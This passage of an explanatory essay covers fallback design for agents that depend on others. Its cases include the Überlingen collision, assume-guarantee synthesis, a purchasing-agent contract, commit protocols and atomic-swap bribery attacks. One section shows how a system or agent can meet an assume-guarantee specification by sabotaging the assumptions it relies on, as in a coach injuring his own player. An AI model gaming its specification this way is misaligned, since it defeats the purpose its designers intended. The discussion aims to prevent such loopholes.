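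Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute from the recordings:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew starts to descend. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
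| 21:34:58 | The Boeing crew starts to obey its order |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the contradiction and pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

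The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions, because the system had no active link to the ground and he missed the Boeing crew's radio call. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and a late arrival at another airport was distracting him. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him.

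Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. They would probably also have missed each other if the Boeing crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, with the Tupolev passing roughly 1,100 feet below, judging by the height of the collision. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and had no way of knowing that the other crew was doing the opposite. As with the two robots, carrying out only half of a joint fallback made the situation worse.

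The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS order. It also blamed the rules for being incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator (FAA), the Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. Each crew was therefore following its own training, and either order of priority might have worked if everyone had used it.

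There had been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Japan mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him and ignored a TCAS order to climb, while a DC-10 on a crossing path descended as TCAS instructed. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision at the last moment, but the sudden maneuver seriously injured nine people on the 747.

### Changing the orders when someone disobeys

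After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures to stress that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre against it. The changes took effect in November 2003. They address the conflict between the two sources of instructions, but a crew may still disobey the advisory out of confusion or habit.

Engineers therefore also changed the avoidance logic. The version on both aircraft could already reverse an order, telling a descending crew to climb instead, but it didn't do so at Überlingen. Engineers had developed a modification, known as CP 112, before the accident. According to the BFU, Eurocontrol's analysis found that with this change TCAS would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had obeyed it. One crew's compliance would then have been enough to prevent the collision, even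 with the other crew still descending.

TCAS version 7.1, published in June 2008, allows additional reversals when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. This makes the fallback more likely to work when a crew disobeys, though at least one crew must still follow its orders in time. A reversal can also go wrong if the disobedient crew belatedly carries out the order it ignored. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls five seconds before the collision.

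The same version also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", as the FAA explains. Pilots who heard the old order were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite.

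## Writing assumptions about others into a fallback specification

TCAS prevents a collision only if at least one crew follows its orders in time, and RSS keeps a car from hitting the one ahead only if that car brakes no harder than a set limit. A designer can state such conditions openly by writing the specification as

A → G,

where A is what she assumes about others and G is what the system guarantees if A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this form to language-model agents that call tools. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

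A system violates this kind of specification only when A holds and G fails, so it can satisfy the specification by making A false.

### Winning by sabotage

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a football coach who promises his club's owners a win, provided none of his players gets injured. He can work hard at winning, or he can injure one of his own players in the last few minutes.

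The traveller at the gate can exploit the same loophole. Suppose his designer wants him home by midnight. She assumes that the gatekeeper will be idle at some point in the evening, and that an idle gatekeeper opens the gate when someone knocks. If the traveller would rather stay out, he can keep the gatekeeper busy with questions until midnight. This makes the first assumption false, so the traveller meets his specification without going home.

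A system can make its own assumptions fail without any bad intent. Synthesis tools, which build a controller automatically from a specification, look for any strategy that satisfies it. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant each request at the next step. It may assume that requests will keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. If the system never grants anything, these assumptions can't both hold, because any second request would break the rule against repeating. The system is then formally correct, even though it is useless.

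The form also frees the system from every obligation once A has failed, for whatever reason. In another of their examples, a flight control system only has to work for fewer than 100 planes, so it may stop serving all of them when the hundredth arrives. This is a serious flaw in a fallback, since people often need one because someone else has failed them. Bloem and colleagues want a system to keep its guarantees as far as it can after an assumption fails, to keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and to help others meet the assumptions. None of the methods they surveyed did all of this.

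### Levels of cooperation

A year later, *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranked systems by how well they treat the assumptions and the guarantees. A system *enforces* a property if the property holds whatever others do. It *keeps a property open* if, from every point the system might reach, at least one course of events makes the property true.

The levels combine seven conditions. A system may enforce A, G, or A → G, and it may keep open A, G, A → G, or A and G together. Each condition can be included or left out, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but many are equivalent. A system that enforces G also keeps G open, so adding the weaker condition changes nothing. A system that enforces A → G and keeps A open must also keep A and G open together, because G must hold on every course where A does. Merging the equivalent combinations leaves 15, one of which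 requires nothing, so there are 14 useful levels.

Six of the 14 enforce A → G and so count as correct in the ordinary sense. The best enforces both A and G. The other eight are for situations where the system can't guarantee correctness. Suppose the knocker has broken and the gatekeeper may not hear the traveller. The traveller can't guarantee anything, but if he waits by the gate instead of wandering off, the gatekeeper could still open it and he could get home.

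The 2015 paper illustrates the levels with a computer-repair contract. The provider promises that whenever the customer's computer breaks, the provider will eventually either deliver a new one or send a technician who repairs it and brings free printing supplies. The provider assumes that every traffic blockade eventually clears and that a technician who can get through will eventually succeed. The contract doesn't mention that the provider itself can block the road.

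| What the provider does | What it enforces | What else it keeps open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | A → G | Nothing |
| Blocks the road but keeps sending supplies | A → G | G, because the computer may start working by itself |
| Sends a technician with supplies | A → G | A, and therefore G |
| Keeps sending new computers but blocks the road | G | Nothing |
| Keeps sending new computers and leaves the road alone | G | A |

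All five satisfy the contract as written, but none enforces both A and G, because the provider can't clear other people's traffic jams. An agent that relies on free agents can rarely force them to behave as it assumes, so it usually can't enforce both either.

Sending computers while blocking the road makes the customer more certain of getting a computer than sending a technician does, but it harms every other driver, so neither option is better on every count. Bloem and colleagues describe the choice between these two levels as a question of selfishness. Obstructing the helpers seems a poor choice if the agent may need the fallback again.

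The synthesis method tries the levels and builds a controller for the highest one available. The designer ranks any levels that are not comparable. While running, the controller moves to a higher level whenever other agents' behavior makes one possible. For example, once the gatekeeper has opened the gate, the traveller can enforce his own return.

In the worst case, the computation time grows doubly exponentially with the specification's length n, roughly as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Ordinary synthesis from the same logic has the same worst case, although the cooperative version builds larger intermediate structures. Designers can avoid much of this computation by using a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), for which ordinary synthesis takes time proportional to the square of the size of the state space. *Environmentally-friendly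 GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) shows how to exclude sabotage within this class.

Deadlines cause a further difficulty, because another agent can break an assumption permanently by missing one. If the gatekeeper is assumed to open the gate within ten minutes and he waits eleven, nothing later can make the assumption true, whatever the traveller does. The 2019 method doesn't count this against the traveller. It assumes that others will do their part unless the system, here the traveller, prevents them, so it rules out only the traveller's own sabotage.

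### Assumptions the agent cannot break

A designer can also remove the loophole by rewording the assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls an assumption *ensurable* if the environment can meet it whatever the controller does. For example, the traveller's designer could assume that the gatekeeper opens within ten minutes of a knock unless the traveller is keeping him busy. If the traveller then asks questions until midnight, the assumption still holds and he fails to meet his guarantee. To meet the specification, he has to knock in time and let the gatekeeper open the gate.

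She should also assume as little as possible, since each assumption can fail. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start with a guarantee that no system could meet unaided and compute what the system needs from its environment. Their algorithm forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is computationally hard, so they settle for a set that would no longer be sufficient if any one condition were removed.

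Other tools check existing specifications. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) looks for superfluous assumptions and for positions from which the system could falsify the assumptions it relies on. The problem persists, and *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) audits automatically built robot supervisors for it.

### Helpers with goals of their own

The levels of cooperation model a helper as an environment with no aims. *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, which Chatterjee and Henzinger introduced in 2007, gives each helper its own specification. The goal is to design every party so that each meets its specification as long as the others meet theirs, even if the others later change how they do so.

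In an example from the 2014 paper, one process sends a signal from time to time and another has to respond one step later. A responder on a fixed timetable works with only one pattern of signals, while one that watches for the signal works with any partner that keeps to its specification. Similarly, a gatekeeper who opens the gate only at nine every night suits a traveller who always returns at nine, but one who answers the bell suits a traveller who returns at any time.

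Assume-guarantee synthesis suits parties who mainly pursue their own interests and try to thwart others only as a secondary aim. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) applied it to protocols that stop a party from later denying its part in an exchange. Of the three formulations the paper compared, only this one worked. One of the other two assumed that the parties would cooperate, and the other assumed that they would try to defeat one another.

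Designers can instead assume that the helpers are rational. In *rational synthesis*, the system computes a plan for everybody and relies on the others to follow it because they can't do better by deviating. Bloem and colleagues object that the guarantee can fail when a helper changes its behavior, even if it still meets its own specification. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) makes the weaker assumption that the others won't use a strategy if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.

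Assume-guarantee synthesis seems the better model for buying from another company. A buyer can read a supplier's terms, but she usually doesn't know what a refund costs the supplier or how much it values her future business. Asking whether a rational supplier would keep those terms is still a useful check, because a supplier with a strong reason to break a promise may well break it.

### A specification for a purchasing agent

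The following specification is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A firm's purchasing agent orders 30 chairs for $6,000 through an online marketplace. The supplier has its own agent, and a payment company's agent takes the money from a prepaid account when the order goes through. The firm wants to be able to cancel until the chairs ship.

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Before the chairs ship, a member of staff cancels, or the supplier's agent changes the price, quantity or delivery date |
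| Home state | No order outstanding, and at least $5,700 back in the firm's account |
| Deadline | Ten days after the trigger |
| Cost limit | $300 in fees |
| Returning coalition | The purchasing agent, the supplier's agent and the payment agent together |
| Assumption about the supplier's agent | After one complete cancellation request, it confirms within one day, stops the shipment, and orders the refund within two more days, keeping at most $240 |
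| Assumption about the payment agent | After a valid refund order, it credits the account within five days, keeping at most $30 |
| Purchasing agent's duties | Send one complete request and at most one reminder a day, and keep the refund account open |
| Signs that an assumption has failed | No confirmation after day 1, no refund order after day 3, no money after day 8, a shipping notice after the cancellation, or a fee above the limit |
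| Unilateral last resort | Withdraw the agent's authority to order, add no money to the prepaid account, write off up to $6,000, and give the claim to a person |

The helpers' time limits total eight days, which leaves two days for a member of staff to chase a late refund. The helpers' fees total $270, within the $300 limit.

The purchasing agent's duties close the loophole in A → G. Without them, it could flood the supplier's agent with messages, as the traveller did with the gatekeeper, or close the account that was due to receive the refund. The helpers' obligations apply only while the purchasing agent meets its own duties, so the purchasing agent can't excuse itself by obstructing them.

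The dates let the firm see when an assumption has failed, which it could never do if the supplier only promised to refund the money eventually. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives a run the status "active" while neither an assumption nor a guarantee has definitely failed, even if an obligation is still pending. A refund owed on day 2 is pending. If the money hasn't arrived by day 9, a helper has failed, and the missed dates show which one.

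The last resort prevents laziness. In full, the specification is

(both assumptions hold → home within ten days for at most $300) and (the firm loses at most $6,000).

The second part assumes nothing about the helpers. It works because the firm never puts more than $6,000 in the account the payment agent can draw from. The resulting state is much worse than a refund, but the firm can reach it without anyone's agreement. The cap doesn't cover legal claims, and the supplier could still sue, so the firm would also want a contract that limits its liability.

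A language-model agent can lose track of a fallback that someone has given it. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wanted refunds for two orders, each to the other order's payment method. If the shop didn't allow that, she would accept refunds to the original methods. A baseline agent treated her preference as the instruction and dropped the alternative. The firm should therefore store the fallback in ordinary software, which can start the last resort on day 10 even if the agent has lost track of it.

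Some terms are easier to enforce than others. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes constraints that a program only states in a prompt, those it checks in code, and those a model can't violate because it lacks the capability. The $6,000 cap belongs in the last group, since nobody can draw money that isn't in the account. Code can count the agent's reminders and check the supplier's replies, but the firm can't limit what the supplier's agent is able to do.

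Under the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for purchases by agents, whoever owns the fare rules calculates the refund. A supplier that owns them could decide that cancelling costs $600, so the purchasing agent should obtain the fee rule before it orders.

### Official guidance

Most official guidance on AI agents covers governing one agent at a time. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework in January 2026, and Australia's cyber agency issued advice with its Five Eyes partners the same year. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists both as single-agent guidance. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, covers agents that deal with each other across organisations. It offers a selection of controls without prescribing any, and it doesn't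 commit the government to a policy.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet in an open setting with no common authority. The chair purchase belongs in the middle group because the marketplace sets rules for everyone. Reid and colleagues warn that deployments in this group face "cross-boundary irreversibility", meaning an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another by itself. It has to rely on cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts, all of which work at human speed. This supports listing the returning coalition before the agent orders anything.

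Their example of an unsanctioned purchase exposes a gap in the specification. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The chair specification would cap the loss but not prevent the mistake. It needs another term requiring the agent to check its authority again just before ordering.

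Reid and colleagues also recommend that the organisations agree on what their terms mean, and that both agents confirm the details in a structured message before committing. For example, suppose the firm means calendar days but both helpers count working days, and the firm cancels on a Friday. The supplier's agent can confirm on Monday and order the refund on Wednesday, and the payment agent can credit the account on the following Wednesday. The money arrives on day 12, two days late, although both helpers have kept their promises as they understood them.

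A clearance period before the order becomes final would also help, because staff could stop the order without needing a refund. So would a dispute clause that names who decides whether the chairs had already shipped when the firm cancelled. That decision probably wouldn't come within the ten-day deadline, so the firm should treat the clause as a way to recover money after the last resort.

The specification would be much weaker without the marketplace's rules. Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty in an open environment as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems. The firm could then rely on neither assumption and would have only the last resort, so it should order only what it can afford to lose.

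Even with common rules, the helpers may fail together. Reid and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations may run on the same commercial model and share its blind spots. If the supplier's agent and the payment agent both misread the same cancellation, a person at the firm will have to sort it out and may need more than two days.

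## Replacing goodwill with deadlines, deposits and third parties

The firm that ordered chairs assumed that the supplier's agent would promptly cancel the order and the payment agent would promptly refund the money. Engineers have found several ways to work with weaker guarantees, and some of the oldest come from databases. When a bank moves money between two branches with separate computers, either both computers must record the transfer or neither can, even if one crashes halfway through.

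### Votes that nobody can take back

The usual method is *two-phase commit*. Suppose a travel agency's computer is the coordinator for a trip that needs a seat from an airline and a room from a hotel.

1. The coordinator sends the job to the airline and the hotel, and each votes yes or no.
2. If both vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit, which makes the bookings final. Otherwise it tells them to abort, which drops them.

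The hotel can withdraw on its own until it votes yes. After that it has to hold the room and wait for the coordinator's decision. *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) points out that no participant can commit until every participant has given up the right to abort alone. Nothing takes effect until everyone has agreed, so there is nothing to compensate, as there would be in a saga. But the hotel may have to wait a long time.

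Suppose the agency's and the airline's computers both crash just after the hotel votes yes. The airline may have voted no, or it may have received the order to commit and issued a ticket before it crashed. The hotel can't tell which, so it can't safely confirm the room or sell it to somebody else. The room stays empty until one of the other two recovers.

Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, proved exactly when the surviving participants can always finish without waiting for the others to recover. Two situations must never arise, and the waiting hotel was in both. In the first, a participant can rule out neither that another has committed nor that another has aborted. In the second, a participant doesn't yet know that all the votes were yes, although another may already have committed.

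Skeen's remedy adds a round of messages. The coordinator first tells everyone that all the votes were yes, and waits for their replies before it tells anyone to commit. If it crashes, the survivors choose a backup coordinator. The backup commits if it has received the message about the yes votes. Otherwise it can safely abort, because nobody can have committed yet. Before announcing its decision, the backup brings all the survivors to its own stage, so that if it crashes too, its successor will decide the same way.

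The hotel no longer depends on the agency's computer, but it now depends on the network. Skeen assumes that messages between working computers always get through and that the network can reliably detect a crash. Skeen and Stonebraker prove that if a broken network can lose messages, no protocol lets every participant finish without waiting. They consider a run that ends in a commit and ask what each participant would decide alone if all the connections were cut at a given moment. The participants would all abort after a cut at the start and all commit after a cut at the end, so there must be a first moment at which a cut would lead some participant to commit. Only one participant has done anything since the previous moment, so the others would still abort, and the outcome would be inconsistent. The best a designer can do is to let one group carry on while the rest wait.

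All these protocols also assume that participants are honest and fail only by crashing or ceasing to respond. They don't cover a hotel that votes yes and then sells the room to a higher bidder.

### A third party on call

When two strangers exchange digital signatures on a contract, whoever signs first may get nothing back if the other is dishonest. No protocol with a fixed number of messages between only the two of them can remove this risk. They could send both signatures to a trusted third party, who would pass them on together, but that takes time and money and reduces their privacy. *Optimistic* contract signing brings in the third party only if needed, so two honest signers who are patient enough can finish without it.

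*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) defines two further properties that signers want. A protocol is *fair* if, whenever one signer has the other's signature, the other can get one in return, with the third party's help if necessary. It is *timely* if a signer can always end the exchange without the other's cooperation, either by getting the other's signature or by making sure that the other can't get one either. A protocol by Boyd and Foo is not timely. Its first signer releases something that the second can later use to obtain her signature, and if he then goes silent, she may never learn whether she has a contract.

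A signer has an *advantage* if she can force the contract to go through and can also force it to fail. Fairness doesn't rule this out, since both signers get the same outcome whichever she picks.

Chadha and colleagues illustrate advantage with a stockbroker who offers shares at a fixed price. The buyer sends back his commitment, which ties up his money, and waits for her to finish. She can still abort by telling the third party, falsely, that he never replied. Meanwhile, she looks for someone to sell her the shares for less. Suppose the agreed price is $50 and the market is equally likely to move to $48 or $52. If she were bound to the sale, she would gain or lose $2 a share and break even on average. Because she can complete the sale at $48 and abort at $52, she gains $1 a share on average. This gain is option value again, but here it goes to the broker at the buyer's expense.

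The theorem is that every fair, timely and optimistic protocol has this flaw. If one signer always waits for the other before calling the third party, the other signer has an advantage at some point. The proof, with the buyer as the one who waits, goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a run in which the two finish without the third party. At the start the broker can't get the buyer's signature without him, and at the end she has it. So there is a first move by the buyer that gives her some chance of getting it even if he does nothing more.
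2. Just before that move, she could end the exchange without him, because the protocol is timely. She had no way to get his signature, so she must have been able to abort.
3. His move was a message to her and not to the third party. She can ignore it and abort exactly as before, and he won't get in first because he is waiting for her.
4. She can also reply and complete the contract. She therefore has both options.

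Going second does not cause the buyer's trouble. In one protocol that Chadha and colleagues discuss, the signer who starts has the advantage, even though the other signer is the first to receive anything he might use to get a signature.

An agent that prefers to trust the other side first can still use such a protocol. It will end up with either a contract or a release, so it always has a way back, but the other side may be able to choose which for as long as the agent waits. The agent should therefore decide how long to wait based on how far the price could move in that time. It should also keep that limit secret, since a broker who doesn't know when the buyer will call the third party can't safely delay. An hour's wait is probably harmless for a buyer of office chairs, but a few seconds may be too long for shares. An agent that never waits doesn't give the other side this choice, but it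 pays for the third party every time.

According to Chadha and colleagues, the most a protocol can do for a patient signer is stop the other signer from *proving* that she has the advantage. The broker then can't prove the buyer's commitment to others, for example to get a better offer from them. Designers call such protocols abuse-free, but they still need an honest third party who answers when called.

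### Escrow without an escrow agent

In many ordinary sales the third party holds the goods as well. *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts* (van der Meyden, 2018) describes Alice and Bob each handing an asset to an escrow agent, Esther, who passes them across once she has both. Esther could steal both assets, give Bob Alice's asset before he hands over his own, or delay the exchange and collect the income from the assets in the meantime.

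Alice and Bob can replace her with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and extend. The program accepts both deposits, exchanges them, and lets either side cancel if the other never deposits. Van der Meyden thinks this still requires trust, because the traders now have to trust the code, and expensive bugs have shown that this can be a mistake.

They also depend on the *miners*, the operators who choose transactions and add them to the record in blocks. Suppose Alice has deposited, gets tired of waiting and sends a request to cancel. Before any miner processes it, Bob deposits and completes the exchange. Van der Meyden writes the requirements in a logic like ATL, and "Alice can recover her asset" is false because of this race. "Alice can recover her asset or get Bob's" is true, provided the miners eventually process her request. That should satisfy her, since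 she wanted Bob's asset, so her home state has to include the completed deal.

### Two deadlines

One program can't hold both assets if they are on different blockchains, so traders use a pair of *hashed time-locked contracts*, a method Tier Nolan proposed on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. A *hash* is a value that is easy to compute from a number but practically impossible to reverse. Each contract has a deadline, and both deadlines here run from the start of the swap.

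1. Alice picks a secret number and gives Bob its hash.
2. Alice locks her coins on her blockchain. Bob can take them by presenting the secret. If he hasn't done so after 48 hours, Alice can take them back.
3. Bob locks his coins on his blockchain with the same hash. Alice can take them by presenting the secret. If she hasn't done so after 24 hours, Bob can take them back.
4. Alice takes Bob's coins, which makes the secret public.
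5. Bob reads the secret and takes Alice's coins.

If Bob never deposits, Alice gets her coins back after 48 hours. If both deposit and Alice then disappears, Bob gets his back after 24 hours. Neither refund requires the other person to do anything.

Bob's refund has to come first because only Alice knows the secret. If she waits until the last minute of the 24 hours to take his coins, he still has a full day to take hers. If the deadlines were reversed, she could take back her own coins after 24 hours and then use the secret to take Bob's, and he would learn the secret too late to claim anything. Equal deadlines are nearly as bad, since she could claim at the last minute and leave him no time to respond. The gap has to be long enough for Bob to notice the secret and for his claim to go through. If neither he nor his software is watching during that day, Alice can end up with both sets of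 coins.

Once Bob has deposited, Alice also has an advantage much like the broker's. She can watch prices until his deadline and complete the swap only if it still suits her. If she lets it lapse, Bob loses the use of his coins for a day and gets nothing in return. Singh and Mandal (2025) call this *griefing* in *4-Swap*. Bob can also do it to Alice by never making his deposit.

The standard solution is a second deposit, which a trader forfeits by walking away. In a 2021 design by Xue and Herlihy, each trader puts up a premium on the other's blockchain. Say Alice puts up 3 and Bob puts up 1. If Bob walks away after Alice has locked her coins, she gets his 1. If Alice lets the swap lapse after both have locked their coins, each takes the other's premium, so she loses 2 overall. She can still walk away, and she will if prices move against her by more than 2.

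A trader who has put up a premium may find that the other trader has already left, and then has to wait for that money instead. Premiums also raise the number of blockchain transactions from four to six. Singh and Mandal's design gets back to four by locking each premium together with the coins, but it requires each trader to already own some of the other's currency, which could be awkward for a person buying it for the first time.

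### Bribing the record keepers

A deadline is only as reliable as the people who record what happened before it. *MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) showed how cheaply a depositor can bribe them. Suppose the claimant presents the secret before the deadline. The depositor announces a refund that will become valid at the deadline and attaches a large fee for whichever miner records it. A miner who records the claim earns a small fee but loses the chance to earn the large one, so the miners leave the claim out until the deadline passes.

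Either side of a swap can have miners hold back the other's claim. Bob can have Alice's claim held back until his refund opens, then take her coins as well, because her claim has already revealed the secret to him. Alice can take Bob's coins first, then pay to have his claim held back until her own refund opens.

Let f be the ordinary fee, c the fee that the claimant offers, and m the smallest miner's share of all the computing power, which is also its chance of making any particular block. The smallest miner is the hardest to tempt, because it is the least likely to be the one that collects the bribe. It will go along if the bribe is more than

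(c − f)/m + f.

If the ordinary fee is 2 cents, the claimant offers 4 cents and the smallest miner has 1 per cent of the mining power, the bribe is $2.02. Tsabary and colleagues found a real Bitcoin contract where a bribe of about $2 could have captured more than $25,000.

The formula doesn't include the length of the deadline, so if every miner thinks ahead, a week's deadline is no safer than a day's. The claimant can prevent the attack by offering a large enough fee from the start, but in this case the fee would have to be about 1 per cent of the sum at stake, or $250 on $25,000.

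The result depends heavily on all the miners thinking ahead. Bitcoin adds about 144 blocks a day. If miners with only a tenth of the computing power ignore the bribe and include whichever transactions pay the most now, the chance that none of them makes a block during a one-day deadline is less than one in three million. In 2020 about 97 per cent of Bitcoin's computers ran software that didn't store transactions before they could be added to a block, so the attack would normally have failed. But Tsabary and colleagues changed that with only 150 lines of code, and miners have a reason to make such changes when more money is at stake.

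### Making cheating expensive

Their repair gives the miners a better offer. The depositor puts up collateral and chooses a second secret, which she must reveal to get the main deposit back. Anyone who knows both secrets can take the deposit at once and the collateral after the deadline. If the depositor tries for a refund after the claimant has revealed the first secret, she reveals the second, and any miner can take everything. A rational depositor doesn't try, because she would lose her collateral as well. If the depositor does try, an honest claimant also loses, which is why the name alludes to mutual assured destruction.

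This only works if somebody is ready to take the money. When Tsabary and colleagues tested the contract on Ethereum, they revealed both secrets in transactions with low fees, and nobody took the deposit. They then tried to take it themselves with a higher fee, but another user, probably a bot, slightly outbid them and took it.

Their proof assumes that neither trader colludes with a miner. Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, object that miners actively seek such deals. By 2021, miners with 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's computing power had begun using private services to make extra money from arranging transactions. Suppose the deposit is 100 and the collateral 20. If everyone is honest, the claimant gets the 100 and the depositor gets her 20 back. A miner could instead offer the depositor 21 for her second secret. He then takes all 120 and keeps 99 after paying her, which leaves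 her 1 better off and the claimant with nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues call this *reverse bribery*, in which the bribe comes out of the large penalty meant to deter cheating.

In their own version, miners who catch a cheat get only a small reward, and the contract destroys the rest. If the reward is 10, a miner can't afford to compensate the depositor for losing her 20. A small reward would normally make the first kind of bribery easier, since the depositor would have to offer only a little more than 10. To prevent this, the contract also makes her reveal her secret several blocks before the refund arrives, so she has to outbid the reward in each of those blocks. With a delay of ten blocks, the bribes come to more than the 100 she is trying to steal. A longer delay allows a smaller collateral, which suits people with little money to tie up.

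A swap needs two such contracts, and combining two that are each safe alone doesn't necessarily make a safe swap. Chung, Masserova and colleagues, in *Rapidash*, prove this for their own contract and then build a swap that is safe. In their model, a coalition of miners and one of the traders can't gain by cheating if it has less than all of the computing power. The guarantee holds only if nobody has an outside reason to wreck the swap, so it doesn't cover a rival who would pay to see Alice fail.

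None of the five designs that Singh and Mandal compare solves every problem. Their own design prevents griefing and ordinary bribery but not reverse bribery, while the one by Chung and colleagues prevents both kinds of bribery but not griefing. Griefing is probably the bigger concern for someone swapping a small sum in a hurry, because a small sum is less likely to make a bribe worth arranging.

### Where the dependence goes

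Each of these mechanisms frees an agent from one helper by relying on another.

| Mechanism | What the agent no longer relies on | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Others undoing steps they have already taken | The coordinator's survival |
| Nonblocking commit | The coordinator's survival | A network that delivers every message and detects crashes |
| Optimistic signing | The other signer finishing honestly | An honest third party, and limits on its own patience |
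| Escrow program | An honest escrow agent | Correct code, and miners who process requests |
| Time-locked swap | The other trader agreeing to a refund | Its own watchfulness, and miners who record claims before the deadline |
| Deposits that miners can seize | Miners turning down the depositor's bribes | Miners making no deals of their own |
| Small rewards and delayed refunds | Miners making no deals of their own | Nobody outside paying to wreck the exchange |

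Depending on miners can still be a great improvement over depending on Bob. Only Bob can agree to refund Alice, but any miner who makes a block in time can record her claim, so she doesn't need any particular miner to cooperate. Bribery is dangerous because it gives all the miners the same reason to leave her claim out.

Deadlines are useful mainly because they change what happens when someone does nothing. In the chair purchase, the firm loses its money if the supplier's agent ignores the cancellation. The firm could instead put the $6,000 in escrow, to be returned automatically unless the supplier proves by a fixed date that the chairs have shipped. If the supplier stayed silent, the firm would get its money back. The firm would then depend on whoever confirms the shipment, perhaps a courier, who has much less reason to cheat.

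A contract can return coins automatically because that only requires changing a record, but it can't open the gate. The gatekeeper could instead leave a deposit with an innkeeper, who gives it to the traveller if he is still outside at nine. With the earlier figures, the gatekeeper loses 5 by opening the gate and the traveller loses 20 by spending the night outside. Any deposit above 5 gives the gatekeeper a reason to open the gate, and a deposit of 20 fully compensates the traveller if he doesn't. If the deposit is above 20, the traveller does better by staying outside and claiming that nobody answered. Even with the right deposit, the innkeeper has to find out whether the traveller knocked.

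## Checking that a fallback will work, and keeps working

A deposit gives the other agents a reason to cooperate, but an agent that depends on them will still want to know, before it acts, whether the whole fallback will work. It can try to prove this from a model, or it can test the fallback. Either way, the answer may be out of date by the time the agent needs the fallback.

### What a proof costs

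A *model checker* is a program that checks whether a model of a system meets a requirement. For a way back, the requirement is the ATL formula expressing that a coalition can force a return. If the model meets it, the result holds for every sequence of moves by the agents outside the coalition, including those no tester would think to try.

*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) reports that the time needed to check a model grows only polynomially with the model's size, but that size is the number of states multiplied by the number of joint moves. The gate model has three states and two players with two moves each, so its size is 3 × 4 = 12. Ten agents with four moves each have 4¹⁰ joint moves, or about a million. If each agent can also be in any of five conditions, there are 5¹⁰ states, or about ten million, and the model's size is about ten trillion.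 Designers therefore usually have to check a simplified model.

This check also assumes that every agent sees the whole state. When agents see only part of it, no algorithm can decide every case. Murano and colleagues note that designers can avoid this problem by considering only *memoryless* strategies, in which an agent's move depends only on what it observes now.

That restriction can produce a wrong "no". Suppose the gate has a keypad that never locks users out and shows nothing after a wrong code. A traveller with a memory can try every code in turn and is certain to get in. A memoryless traveller sees the same blank keypad each time, so he enters the same code forever, and the checker reports that he can't return. A "yes" is still reliable, because a traveller with a memory can also follow a memoryless plan.

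Researchers have also kept the assumption that agents have memory and instead limited what agents can hide from each other, for example by making every move public. An algorithm can then check whether a fallback will work, but its running time grows too fast for practical use.

### Small violations

An ordinary check gives little information about what happens when a helper does slightly less than assumed, because once the assumption in the specification A → G fails, anything the system does satisfies it. Murano and colleagues address this with *robust ATL*, which replaces true and false with five grades. The table applies these grades to the assumption that the gatekeeper is at his post every night.

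| Grade | What the gatekeeper does |
|---|---|
| Always | He never misses a night |
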